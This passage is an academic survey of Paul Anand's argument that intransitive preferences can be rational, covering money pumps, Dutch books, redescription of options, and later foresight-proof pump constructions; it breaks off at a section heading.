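# Paul Anand's defence of rational intransitive preference against money pumps

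## Why rational preferences were thought to be transitive, up to 1986

Preferences are transitive when a person who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Most economists and decision theorists have treated transitivity as a condition of rationality, and their best-known reason is that a trader could drain the money of anyone whose preferences violate it. Paul Anand, who holds a chair in economics, decision sciences and philosophy at the Open University in Britain, rejects both the condition and this argument for it. He questioned the axioms of rational choice in a 1987 article and discussed their interpretation in a 1990 article. He made his full case in 1993, in the *Economic Journal* paper *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* and the Oxford monograph *Foundations of Rational Choice Under Risk*, and returned to it in a 2009 handbook chapter, *The Rationality of Intransitive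 Preference*.

### Preferences, and how they fail to be transitive

A ≻ B means that an agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) defines both in terms of one weaker relation, ≿, or "at least as preferred as". The agent strictly prefers A to B when A ≿ B but not B ≿ A, and she is indifferent when both A ≿ B and B ≿ A.

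Someone choosing between an apple and an orange may neither prefer one nor be indifferent, because she cannot compare them. Making one option slightly worse, say by charging a cent for the apple, helps distinguish this from indifference. If she was indifferent, she now prefers the orange, whereas if she couldn't compare them before, she probably still can't. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most applications of the logic of preference take completeness for granted.

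Suppose an agent has A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Transitivity requires A ≻ C. She violates it if C ≻ A, which makes her preferences cyclic, but also if she is indifferent between A and C or can't compare them. A milder failure involves only one strict preference, as when A ≻ B, B ∼ C and C ∼ A. This is consistent with the transitivity of strict preference but violates the transitivity of ≿, which the standard theory uses.

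Gustafsson illustrates two of these failures with a cup of coffee. In the example, you like sweet coffee and can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. If you care only about taste, you are indifferent between one and two and between two and three, but you prefer three to one. These preferences are intransitive but not cyclic. If you also prefer less sugar whenever you can't taste the difference, you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle.

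Cycles can also come from a principle that sounds reasonable, such as always siding with the majority. Suppose a third of voters rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A committed democrat who follows the majority therefore has cyclic preferences, although each voter's preferences are transitive.

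### The axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory is the theory that a rational agent ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it an axiomatic footing in 1944. Write ApC for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. In the form that Gustafsson uses, the axioms are these:

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
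- **Transitivity.** If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- **Independence.** If A ≻ B, then ApC ≻ BpC, for any C and any p above 0 and below 1. Mixing the same chance of the same third thing into both options doesn't flip the preference.
- **Continuity.** If A ≻ B ≻ C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other lottery between them is worse than B. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for the second candy bar, violates this axiom.

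The representation theorem takes an agent who satisfies all four and concludes that there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that she weakly prefers X to Y exactly when

p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ) ≥ q₁u(o₁) + … + qₙu(oₙ),

where the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes under X and the q's their probabilities under Y. The numbers are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, like degrees of longitude.

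Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a congressman named Wright whose education bill has an anti-segregation clause. He thinks the bill has one chance in three of passing with the clause and is practically certain to pass without it. If he values the weakened bill exactly halfway between the full bill and defeat, he can score the full bill 2, the weakened bill 1 and defeat 0. Keeping the clause is then worth (1/3)·2 + (2/3)·0 = 2/3, and dropping it is worth 1, so he drops it. He should keep it only if the step from the weakened bill to the full one matters more than twice as much to him as the step from defeat to the weakened bill.

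Nobody could drop transitivity and keep the rest, because if A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, then u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), which is impossible. But the theorem only connects the axioms to the formula. It doesn't show why a rational person should satisfy the axioms. The classic argument for transitivity came from the same 1955 paper, in a story about a job offer.

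### The money pump

Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000 (a), an associate professor at $5,500 (b) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (c). Each of his preferences looks sensible by itself. He prefers a to b, and b to c, because the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in salary. But he prefers c to a, because the $1,000 difference in salary is large enough to outweigh rank.

Davidson and colleagues raised two objections to Mr. S.'s preferences. They stated the first explicitly: he cannot choose rationally. They took a rational choice to be one that selects an option to which no other is preferred, and whichever post Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. The second objection is a story, for which they thanked Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The department head notices that Mr. S. prefers b, the associate professorship, to c, and lets him have b for $25. Mr. S. pays another $25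 to move up to a, the full professorship. As he walks away content, the department head calls him back, having just realised that he prefers c to a, and offers to arrange that too.

The scene ends before the third payment. Gustafsson doubts that it was meant to show an agent paying for what he could have kept for free. It may have been meant only to illustrate that Mr. S. would regret any choice. The name "money pump" dates from 1965. Gustafsson also finds the full version of the argument in work from that year, but *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* credits it to the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969.

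In the full version the agent has A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, starts with A, and pays a dollar for each trade.

| Offer | Why she accepts | She now holds | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | C ≻ A | C | $1 |
| B for C | B ≻ C | B | $2 |
| A for B | A ≻ B | A | $3 |

She is back where she started, three dollars poorer, and the trader can begin again. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the point, her preferences have led her to a strictly worse result than she could have had by refusing every offer, and any other loss she cares about would serve as well as dollars.

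Quite a lot has to be in place for this to work:

1. She acts on her preferences, and holds each one by enough of a margin to pay for it. If a dollar is too much the trader can charge a cent, but an agent who would never pay anything is safe.
2. Her preferences stay the same from the first trade to the last. Anand later objected that she may revise them.
3. The A she ends with is the same option as the A she began with, apart from the money.
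4. She treats each offer as if it were the only one she will ever get. An agent who sees the whole series coming can stop partway, though later authors designed pumps that catch her as well.
5. It is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free.
6. If a set of preferences would force her into irrationality in one possible situation, the preferences are at fault everywhere. Without this, she could reply that she is never going to meet such a trader.

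The 1955 paper already discusses the third assumption. A common objection to transitivity is that someone might prefer x to y and y to z on Monday, but z to x on Tuesday. Davidson and colleagues answered that x on Monday and x on Tuesday are then different alternatives, so the apparent violation disappears. This reply is reasonable but dangerous, because Mr. S. could use it too. Anand's argument that any intransitive behaviour has a transitive redescription starts from this kind of reply.

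Their argument that Mr. S. cannot choose also has a weak point, its rule of choice. Gustafsson discusses a rival rule that excludes an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. In a simple three-way cycle, this rule excludes nothing, so Mr. S. may take any of the three jobs. The money pump doesn't depend on either rule, because Mr. S. faces only two options at a time, which is probably why it became the more famous argument.

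Davidson and colleagues relied on the impossibility of choice to defend much more than transitivity. Suppose an agent ranks four options a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. She regards b as exactly as good as an even chance of a or c, and c as exactly as good as an even chance of b or d. The four are then evenly spaced in value, so b should be worth a 2/3 chance of a with d otherwise. But suppose she says that b is worth only a 3/5 chance. If she is offered either b or a 5/8 chance of a with d otherwise, the lottery is better than b, because 5/8 is more than 3/5, and also worse than b, because 5/8 is less than 2/3. Whichever she takes, she prefers the other. Davidson and colleagues thought it fairly obvious that one could build such a case against any departure from the expected-utility pattern. So if a rational agent *can* have preferences on which every option loses to some other, this defence of the other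 axioms fails along with the defence of transitivity.

### What the pump leaves out

The trades in the table work only because every preference in the cycle is strict. An agent with A ≻ B ≻ C who is indifferent between A and C has no reason to pay for the first swap. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, draws the consequence that the classic pump falls short of a defence of transitivity, whatever one thinks of its other steps. In his view the most interesting repair is one that Gustafsson published in 2010, which replaces the three options with three lotteries. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments*, exactly one of three events will happen, and the gambles pay as follows:

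| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

In event 1, G₁ gives her A where G₂ gives her B, and she prefers A. In event 2, G₁ gives her B instead of C, and she prefers B. In event 3, it gives her C instead of A, and she is indifferent between them. G₁ is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so she should prefer it. The same reasoning gives G₂ ≻ G₃ and G₃ ≻ G₁, which completes a strict cycle that the trader can again exploit. This argument needs an extra premise, that she prefers a gamble which is at least as good in every event and better in some. It also needs completeness, because an agent who cannot compare A with C is not indifferent between them.

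### Dutch books

People often mention the money pump in the same breath as the Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. She regards both of these as fair:

- Pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains.
- Pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't.

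She pays $1.20 and collects $1.00, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. What she wants is not odd, but her degrees of belief add up to 1.2, and the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. A money pump instead targets the structure of its victim's preferences, and the victim needn't be uncertain about anything. It also needs a series of trades, whereas a bookmaker can sell both tickets at once. Frank Ramsey had the Dutch book idea well before the example of Mr. S. appeared, and later authors have classed each argument as a form of the other.

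### Doubts before Anand

Before the 1980s, most arguments about expected utility concerned independence. The French economist Maurice Allais confronted the statistician Leonard Savage over it at a colloquium in Paris in 1952. In Allais's counterexample, using the textbook's numbers, people first choose between £1,000 for sure and a gamble that pays £1,000 with probability 80%, £1,200 with probability 19% and nothing with probability 1%. Many take the sure £1,000. They then choose between a 20% chance of £1,000 and a 19% chance of £1,200, and many take the chance of £1,200. The second pair is the first with an 80% chance of £1,000 removed from both options, so by independence anyone who prefers the sure £1,000 in the first pair should prefer the 20% chance of £1,000 in the second.

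Transitivity had a quieter time. Tversky's experiments of 1969 found intransitive choices, but a finding about how people choose leaves open whether they are rational to choose that way. The more direct challenge came from regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in the *Economic Journal* in 1982 and presented as an alternative theory of *rational* choice. On their account an agent looks, in each possible state of the world, at what she would get and what she would have got from the option she turned down, and large gaps weigh disproportionately. It takes only a small example to see that this can produce cycles. Let three states be equally likely, and let the payoffs in units of satisfaction be:

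| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

X does worse than Y by one unit in two of the states and better by two units in the third. If a gap of two counts for more than twice a gap of one, the agent prefers X. The same calculation leads her to prefer Y to Z, and Z to X. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent between all three, since each gives an equal chance of 0, 1 or 2. The cycle therefore arises only if the agent cares about more than the probabilities of the outcomes. *Reconsiderations in the Foundations of Decision under Uncertainty* (1987) suggests refocusing the old dispute between Allais and Savage on transitivity and the principle that only the probabilities of outcomes matter.

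Peter Fishburn, a mathematician at Bell Labs, took a more abstract approach. In expected utility theory, the strength of a preference for X over Y is the difference between two numbers, one for each option. Fishburn instead assigned a single number to the pair, which needn't be a difference between separate values for X and Y. This allows cyclic preferences while preserving much of the mathematics. By 1983 he could also find no logical or moral basis for transitivity, apart from its obvious usefulness in practice. That exception is important because the money pump is an argument about what happens to intransitive people in practice, and Fishburn's mathematics doesn't show how Mr. S. should respond when the department head offers him another trade.

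## Anand's argument that transitivity depends on description, 1990 to 1993

Davidson and colleagues removed an apparent violation of transitivity by counting x on Monday and x on Tuesday as different alternatives. In 1990 Anand generalised this move, arguing that a theorist can redescribe any intransitive behaviour so that it satisfies transitivity, and any transitive behaviour so that it violates transitivity. He called this the translation theorem. He repeated it in his 1993 book and concluded, as quoted by Kirchsteiger and Puppe in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences* (1996), that "transitivity is a matter of language, not of behaviour".

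### Removing a cycle and making one

Anand used the term "choice primitives" for the basic objects, under a given description, that choice axioms relate to one another. "Steak" can be a primitive, but so can "steak in a good restaurant" or "steak when the alternative is salmon". An observer sees only that a person takes one thing and leaves another. The description determines whether the thing she takes today is the same option as the thing she left yesterday.

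Suppose she takes a when the alternative is b, b when the alternative is c, and c when the alternative is a. This is a cycle. Now write a(b) for "a when the alternative is b". Her choices become:

- a(b) ≻ b(a)
- b(c) ≻ c(b)
- c(a) ≻ a(c)

There are now six primitives, and each appears once. Transitivity only restricts preferences linked by a shared option, as B links A ≻ B and B ≻ C. These three preferences share no options, so they can't violate it. Splitting only one of the three original options also removes the violation. Filipović (2024) does this in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, which gives a(b) ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a(c), an ordinary ranking of four options.

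The opposite translation starts with someone who makes transitive choices, choosing a over b, b over c, and a over c. The names in this table are only an example of how to turn those choices into a cycle.

| Menu | She takes | New names | Her choice under the new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | a is "x", b is "y" | x ≻ y |
| b or c | b | b is "y", c is "z" | y ≻ z |
| a or c | a | a is "z", c is "x" | z ≻ x |

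Nothing about her behaviour has changed, but she now prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

This second trick looks much more like cheating, because it gives two different options the same name. Here "x" means a on one menu and c on another. Making orderly choices look cyclic requires merging options like this, since splitting them can't create a cycle. If there were a cycle among the split options, erasing the distinctions would leave a cycle among the original ones. Nobody would merge different options on purpose, but an observer could easily do it by accident if they differ in a way she can't see.

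### One steak or two

Kirchsteiger and Puppe describe such an accident, adapting an example from a 1957 book on game theory. A lady in a strange city walks into a modest restaurant that offers salmon at $2.50 and steak at $4.00. She doesn't trust the kitchen with a steak, so she takes the salmon. The next evening, a different restaurant offers salmon and frog legs, and she takes the frog legs. On the third evening, a third restaurant offers frog legs and steak, and she takes the steak. She has chosen salmon over steak, frog legs over salmon, and steak over frog legs.

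Her preferences are nevertheless transitive. From best to worst, she ranks a good steak, frog legs, salmon and a bad steak, and she assumes that a restaurant with frog legs on the menu cooks steak well. The cycle appears only because the observer described both the good steak and the bad steak as "steak".

An observer who wanted to describe the options as "good steak" and "bad steak" couldn't rely on inspecting the meat, because the lady acts on what she believes about the steaks, and the steaks themselves might turn out to be identical. An experimenter also usually has to list the options before anyone chooses. She could revise the list afterwards, but if her only reason is that the new list makes the choices transitive, she has assumed what she set out to test. Treating meals on different evenings as different goods doesn't help much either, since one could ask the lady about all three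 menus at the same time.

Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove that a cycle can arise even when the menu reveals only a tiny amount of information. In their model, an agent chooses between pairs drawn from three options, x, y and z, whose quality she can't observe. Depending on the qualities, one of six transitive rankings is the right one for her. She assigns probabilities to the six rankings, which may differ from one pair to another, and a rule turns these probabilities into a choice. The theorem requires only that the rule always pick exactly one option, and that it pick x over y if she is certain that x is better. If her beliefs may vary with the menu at all, then however tightly that variation is limited, some beliefs within the limit produce a cycle.

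Kirchsteiger and Puppe use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find beliefs at which the choice between x and y and the choice between y and z are both about to flip. If she would take z over x with these beliefs, a slight change in her beliefs on one menu makes her take x over y, and a slight change on another makes her take y over z, which completes a cycle. If she would take x over z instead, the opposite changes produce a cycle in the other direction. A second theorem adds two mild conditions, roughly that near-certainty also settles the choice and that better evidence for an option never counts against it. Under these conditions, the beliefs that produce cycles fill a region with some volume, rather than a few isolated points.

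Cycles may still be rare. When the menu reveals very little, a cycle requires the agent to be close to switching on two choices at once, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often that happens. But an experimenter can't assume that small influences are safe to leave out. If she sees a cycle, she can't infer that the subject's preferences are intransitive unless she also assumes, as some economists do, that preference is nothing more than what choices reveal.

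### Fixing the description

Anand thought that theorists must agree on the choice primitives before they look at anyone's behaviour. Otherwise they can pick a convention afterwards that makes the behaviour count as violating or satisfying transitivity, or any other axiom.

Anand considered an obvious candidate for such a convention, which is to include in each primitive everything that the agent cares about. If the lady cares about the quality of her steak, the primitive includes its quality. But people can care about anything, including which option they turned down and whether their choice annoyed someone. Once the primitives include all of this, no choice can count against transitivity. Anand concluded that theorists can't have both of the things they want, which are axioms with behavioural content, so that some possible behaviour would violate them, and a "hands-off" theory that they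 can apply without examining each case. He compared achieving both to squaring the circle.

Anand made a related objection to the idea that transitivity is a norm because people readily accept it when they hear it. They accept a sentence, which sounds more or less convincing depending on how they picture the options, but theorists then apply the axiom to options described in any way. Someone who agrees that she should prefer A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C has agreed to little until she knows what will count as the same A.

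This seems right as an argument about testing, but its implications for rationality are less clear. The lady in the restaurant knows what she is comparing, even if the observer doesn't. Similarly, if someone says "it is raining and it isn't", a charitable listener can suppose that she means two different towns. But she meant something in particular and either contradicted herself or didn't, so nobody concludes that contradiction is a matter of language.

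A defender of transitivity can therefore say that the right description captures the agent's reasons. Suppose a customer orders apple tart, hears that there is also lemon pie, and switches to cheesecake. If she knows that this café drops its oldest cake whenever it adds a new one, she is choosing the last cheesecake she will get there, which is a different option from the one she passed over. If she made up that belief when someone challenged her, it does not make the option different. An investigator has to ask questions and check the answers to tell these cases apart. Anand was right that the theory then depends on such inquiry, but the choice of description is no longer arbitrary.

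The harder problem is that people can have sincere reasons that are no good.

### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991), with the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome. If staying at home as a coward and staying at home with honour are different outcomes, he is ranking four outcomes, and his preferences don't form a cycle.

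That seems fair to Maurice, but Filipović gives the contrasting example of Herb, an investor who can buy shares in Fiat, Renault or Volkswagen and cares only about his return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, simply because he has strong feelings about certain pairings. He hates the thought of choosing Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, though he likes it well enough when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, his preferences are transitive too. Anyone's preferences can be redescribed in this way, so if the redescription is allowed for Herb, transitivity rules out no preferences at all.

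Broome's solution is to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, Maurice may draw his distinction. Herb may not distinguish one Fiat from another, so his preferences form a cycle. Alternatively, Herb may distinguish as many Fiats as he likes but must be indifferent between them. Broome regarded the two rules as the same condition.

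With either rule, transitivity constrains preferences, but both rules conflict with a view many decision theorists take from Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and reason forbids only inconsistent combinations. Broome's rules exclude particular preferences, or particular distinctions, before consistency is considered. He took this to show that the moderate Humean view is unstable. A Humean who rejects all such rules must allow any pattern of preferences among the options people can actually choose between.

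It is also hard to say which reasons are good enough to split an outcome. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for doing so after turning down real mountains. If feeling silly is a good enough reason, it is unclear why Herb's hatred isn't. If it is not, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that bothers him.

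In 1996 another philosopher, James Dreier, tried to save the Humean view without any such list of approved reasons. If Maurice really ranks four things, he should prefer staying at home with honour to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But he can imagine it, and if he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive. On this view transitivity does constrain people, but mostly in choices they can only imagine. When the observer splits a cycle over three options into six primitives, only three of the fifteen possible pairs can be real choices.

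This test doesn't stop Herb, who may sincerely prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen. It may also give the wrong result for some people. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, invents Mauricette, who has the same preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She likes skiing better than staying at home, and Rome better than skiing, but going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. Maurice's imaginary comparison is the wrong one for her, since nothing about staying at home changes when the alternative is the mountains. One could check every comparison of this kind, but Mamou thinks that this would be demanding for her and still wouldn't explain what she is choosing between.

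Mamou thinks decision theory starts from a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are acceptable. Without that separate theory, this is the convention Anand had rejected in 1990, and it permits Herb's case. Filipović thinks the whole search is unpromising. If what counts as a difference depends on the agent's interests, the rule permits too much, and if it depends on something else, one needs norms beyond consistency. He suggests leaving the outcomes as they are and accepting that transitivity is required only in some domains.

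The translation theorem bears on rationality, though less directly than Anand's slogan suggests. A critic can't condemn preferences as irrational just because they are cyclic. The critic also needs a view about which differences between options matter, and the axioms don't contain one. But the theorem can't show that cyclic preferences are rational either, because it applies equally to Herb and Maurice, and only one of them has a reasonable justification for the cycle.

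### A cycle with nothing hidden

Anand's 1993 book has a chapter "in praise of intransitive preference", and praise needs more than a theorem about redescription. It needs a case in which everyone agrees on what the options are and the cycle still looks sensible. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, argue that such cases arise in choices between gambles. Suppose an agent is choosing between three portfolios:

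- **A** pays 4 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 1.
- **B** pays 3 for certain.
- **C** pays 5 with probability 1/3, and otherwise 2.

The payoffs of A and C are independent. Each portfolio pays 3 on average, so someone who cared only about the average would be indifferent. But this agent wants whichever portfolio will pay more, and doesn't care how much more. She might be a fund manager whose clients check only whether the portfolio she turned down did better.

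She picks A over B, because A pays more whenever it pays 4, which has probability 2/3. She picks B over C, because B pays more whenever C pays 2, which also has probability 2/3. C pays more than A if C pays 5, which has probability 1/3, or if C pays 2 and A pays 1, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The total is 5/9, so she picks C over A, which completes the cycle.

The title of Butler and Blavatskyy's paper refers to the cycle that majority voting can produce. Listing every possible outcome for the three portfolios shows the connection.

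| A pays | C pays | Probability | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4/9 | A, B, C |
| 4 | 5 | 2/9 | C, A, B |
| 1 | 2 | 2/9 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 5 | 1/9 | C, B, A |

These can be treated as nine voters, four of whom rank the portfolios in the order A, B, C. Six of the nine put A above B, six put B above C, and five put C above A. The agent conducts this vote mentally.

If she can have any of the three, A comes first with probability 4/9, C with 3/9 and B with 2/9, so she takes A. She has a definite choice and a reason for it, whereas Davidson and colleagues had thought that a person with cyclic preferences can't choose rationally, since she prefers something else to whatever she takes. Oddly, if someone withdraws B, which she wasn't going to take, she switches from A to C. This is because B comes first only when A pays 1 and C pays 2, so without B all of those wins go to C.

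A defender of transitivity can reply that she has only one goal, the best chance of coming out ahead, and that it never changes. What changes is the option. "A against B" offers her a 2/3 chance of coming out ahead, while "A against C" offers only 4/9. With the rival written into the description, there are six options:

| Option | Chance of coming out ahead |
|---|---|
| A against B | 2/3 |
| B against C | 2/3 |
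| C against A | 5/9 |
| A against C | 4/9 |
| B against A | 1/3 |
| C against B | 1/3 |

She always prefers the larger number, so her preferences are transitive. They even pass Dreier's test, since she can compare any two rows, including pairs she could never face as a choice.

Butler and Blavatskyy conclude that intransitive choices can be justified, and there is a good reason to agree. Portfolio A pays 4 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise, whatever else is on offer, and expected utility theory gives such a gamble a single value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. If "A against B" and "A against C" can have different values, preferences can still be called transitive, but their transitivity no longer supports expected utility theory. It may be silly to care only about which portfolio pays more and not about the size of the gap, but that is a criticism of what the chooser wants, and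 Humeans don't think that rationality settles what people should want.

The new description also gives her no protection from a money pump, because the trader has three portfolios to sell, not six.

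## Anand's objection to the money pump, and the answers to it, 1987 to 2022

A trader who works the classic money pump relies on three facts about his customer. Her preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, so each of these is true of her:

- If she held A and he offered her C for a dollar, she would accept.
- If she held C and he offered her B for a dollar, she would accept.
- If she held B and he offered her A for a dollar, she would accept.

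Anand objected in both of his 1993 works that these three facts don't establish a money pump. He reads a preference for A over B as a conditional about a single exchange. Three such conditionals can all be true even if the agent would never make all three trades in a row.

The same inference fails with loans. Suppose a man has £60 to last him until Friday. If Ann asked to borrow £50, he would lend it to her, and the same is true of Bob and of Carol. It doesn't follow that he would lend £150, because after lending to Ann he would have only £10 left. Logicians call this mistake strengthening the antecedent, which means inferring "if p and r, then q" from "if p, then q". The last conditional about the customer concerns someone who holds B, but the trader needs it to be true of someone who holds B and gave up A two trades ago.

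A defender of the money-pump argument can reply that the lender has run short of money, while the customer has plenty. Little has changed for her except her history. The defender must therefore also assume that her history makes no difference to what she should do next, and much of the later debate is about whether that is true.

### Memory, foresight and a place to stop

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (1987) and Robin Cubitt and Sugden (2001) shared Anand's view that the classic pump requires a customer without memory or foresight. Memory alone isn't much protection, because if she only notices the pattern when the trader offers to sell A back to her, she has already paid two dollars to exchange A for B, which she likes less.

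Foresight works better. Suppose she knows that three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the series. She can start with the last offer and work back, a method called backward induction. At the last offer she would pay for A, since she prefers it to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and three dollars less, so she would rather refuse it and keep C. Accepting the first offer then means getting C for one dollar, which she prefers to keeping A. So she accepts the first offer, is happy with the trade, and refuses the second.

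Gustafsson agrees that the classic pump fails for this reason. He cites Anand for the requirement that the customer know the whole set-up in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. He is less persuaded by Anand's objection that she may revise her preferences as she trades. He thinks that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to escape the trader, the argument against them has succeeded. This seems right if she can escape only by revising them, but a customer with foresight escapes the classic pump without doing so.

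The philosopher Frederic Schick had already given the foresight reply in 1986, in a paper that also dealt with Dutch books. Someone who would pay 60 cents for either of the two rain tickets can see that the pair costs $1.20 and pays only $1.00, so she can refuse it. Schick argued that the value of a package needn't be the sum of the values of its parts. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), found this convincing for bets that a bookmaker offers all at once.

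The philosopher David Lewis thought that such replies miss the point of a Dutch book. Crooked bookmakers are rare, and one can refuse to deal with them. In his view, the fault is that the victim has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. But she values the pair of tickets at $1.20 only if the values of the two tickets add up, which Schick denied. One could make Lewis's charge against cyclic preferences too, since moving from A to B looks bad to the customer in one step and good in two. However, she approves of the two steps separately, and Anand's objection is that this doesn't commit her to approving of the whole move.

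Butler and Blavatskyy identify a definite point at which the customer stops trading. Their investor has the same cyclic preferences over three portfolios, but when she can have any of them, she takes A, the one most likely to pay the most. If she knows that the trader stocks all three, she can treat the series of trades as a single choice among them. She never trades if she starts with A, pays one fee if she starts with B, and pays two if she starts with C, because she has to go through B to reach A. Once she has A, she refuses further offers.

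This rule helps only someone who can choose from three options at once, which Davidson and colleagues had thought impossible for a person with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson revived their argument in 2013 without the trader. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replied that a person's preferences between pairs needn't determine his preference among all three. For example, Maurice, who goes mountaineering only because staying at home would look cowardly, can pick Rome from the full list because nobody will think him a coward for going there.

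Levy also considers someone who lacks Maurice's excuse and has to treat "C rather than A" and "C rather than B" as equivalent. But "C rather than A or B" is a further option, which he may rank below A, so he can take A without regret. This shows that he can make a settled choice, but not which choice is sensible. The investor has a reason to pick A from the three portfolios, whereas Mr. S. has only his views about rank and salary, which don't single out a job.

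### Pumps that foresight doesn't stop

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the money pump, but two years later he found one that it doesn't stop. In this pump, the trader makes exactly three offers, and if the customer refuses one, the trader repeats it at the next stage instead of leaving. What she ends up with depends only on how many times she says yes.

| Trades she makes | She ends with |
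|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C, and has paid $1 |
| 2 | B, and has paid $2 |
| 3 | A, and has paid $3 |

She prefers each row to the one above it. At the third stage she will accept whatever the trader offers, because she has no later trades to consider. She knows this at the second stage, so accepting there means making one more trade in total than refusing would, and she prefers to make one more. The same is true at the first stage, where she is in effect choosing between the last two rows of the table. She therefore makes all three trades and pays three dollars for the A she began with, even though she foresaw this result. Refusing every offer would have left her with A for free, but she can't rely on herself to keep refusing.

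The difficulty is that this reasoning requires her to predict what she would do at stages she could reach only by making a mistake. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty imagines her after two refusals in a row, both irrational by the standard of backward induction. She might conclude that she is prone to irrational refusals and expect another. The argument depends on her predicting that she will choose rationally from then on, so it fails if she can't.

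Dougherty's own pump doesn't require any predictions. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A seller offers her a pint of strawberry for her pint of vanilla plus any sum she chooses. He also offers chocolate for strawberry, and vanilla for chocolate. Whatever she does about the other two, accepting the first offer leaves her with one more pint of strawberry, one fewer of vanilla and slightly less money, which she prefers. Similar reasoning applies to each of the other swaps. She accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money.

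Dougherty notes that the pump works only if accepting one offer doesn't cause her to accept or refuse another, and if her preference between flavours stays the same however much ice cream she has. Someone whose preferences form a cycle only when she owns a single pint would escape the pump. Dougherty finds this unsatisfying because her preferences also seem irrational to him. Anand could also reject the second condition, since it turns "she would swap vanilla for strawberry" into "she would swap vanilla for strawberry whatever else she had", which strengthens the antecedent by assumption. The pump also doesn't work on Mr. S., because he can't hold three posts at once.

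In *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, Rabinowicz (2001) looked for another way around the problem of trust. In 2020, he and Gustafsson published a simpler pump, in which the customer pays at the start. She holds A, and A⁻ means A minus a penny.

| Step | She can take | Or she can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | go on to step 2 |
| 2 | B | go on to step 3 |
| 3 | C | keep A |

At step 3 she would take C, since she prefers it to A. Continuing at step 2 would therefore get her C, so she would take B instead. Continuing at step 1 would then get her B, and she prefers A⁻ to B. So she pays the penny at step 1, although she could have had A for free at the end of the series.

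The pump stops at her first choice, so she never has to act after a mistake. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* points out that ordinary backward induction implausibly assumes she would stay rational, and keep trusting herself, even after irrational choices. Gustafsson avoids this assumption with a proof by contradiction. Suppose she could reach step 3 without having done anything irrational. She would then still be rational and would take C. But she could have foreseen this at step 2, so by going on she gave up B for C, which was irrational. Now suppose she could reach step 2 without having done anything irrational. She would take B there, and she could have foreseen that at step 1, so by going on she gave up A⁻ for B, which was also irrational. The only rational move at step 1 is therefore to pay.

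The loss need not be small. Gustafsson describes a longer series in which the agent pays over a million dollars. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) have since given a money-pump argument against preferring known odds to unknown ones. It also avoids assuming that a rational agent expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

### Whether the past should count

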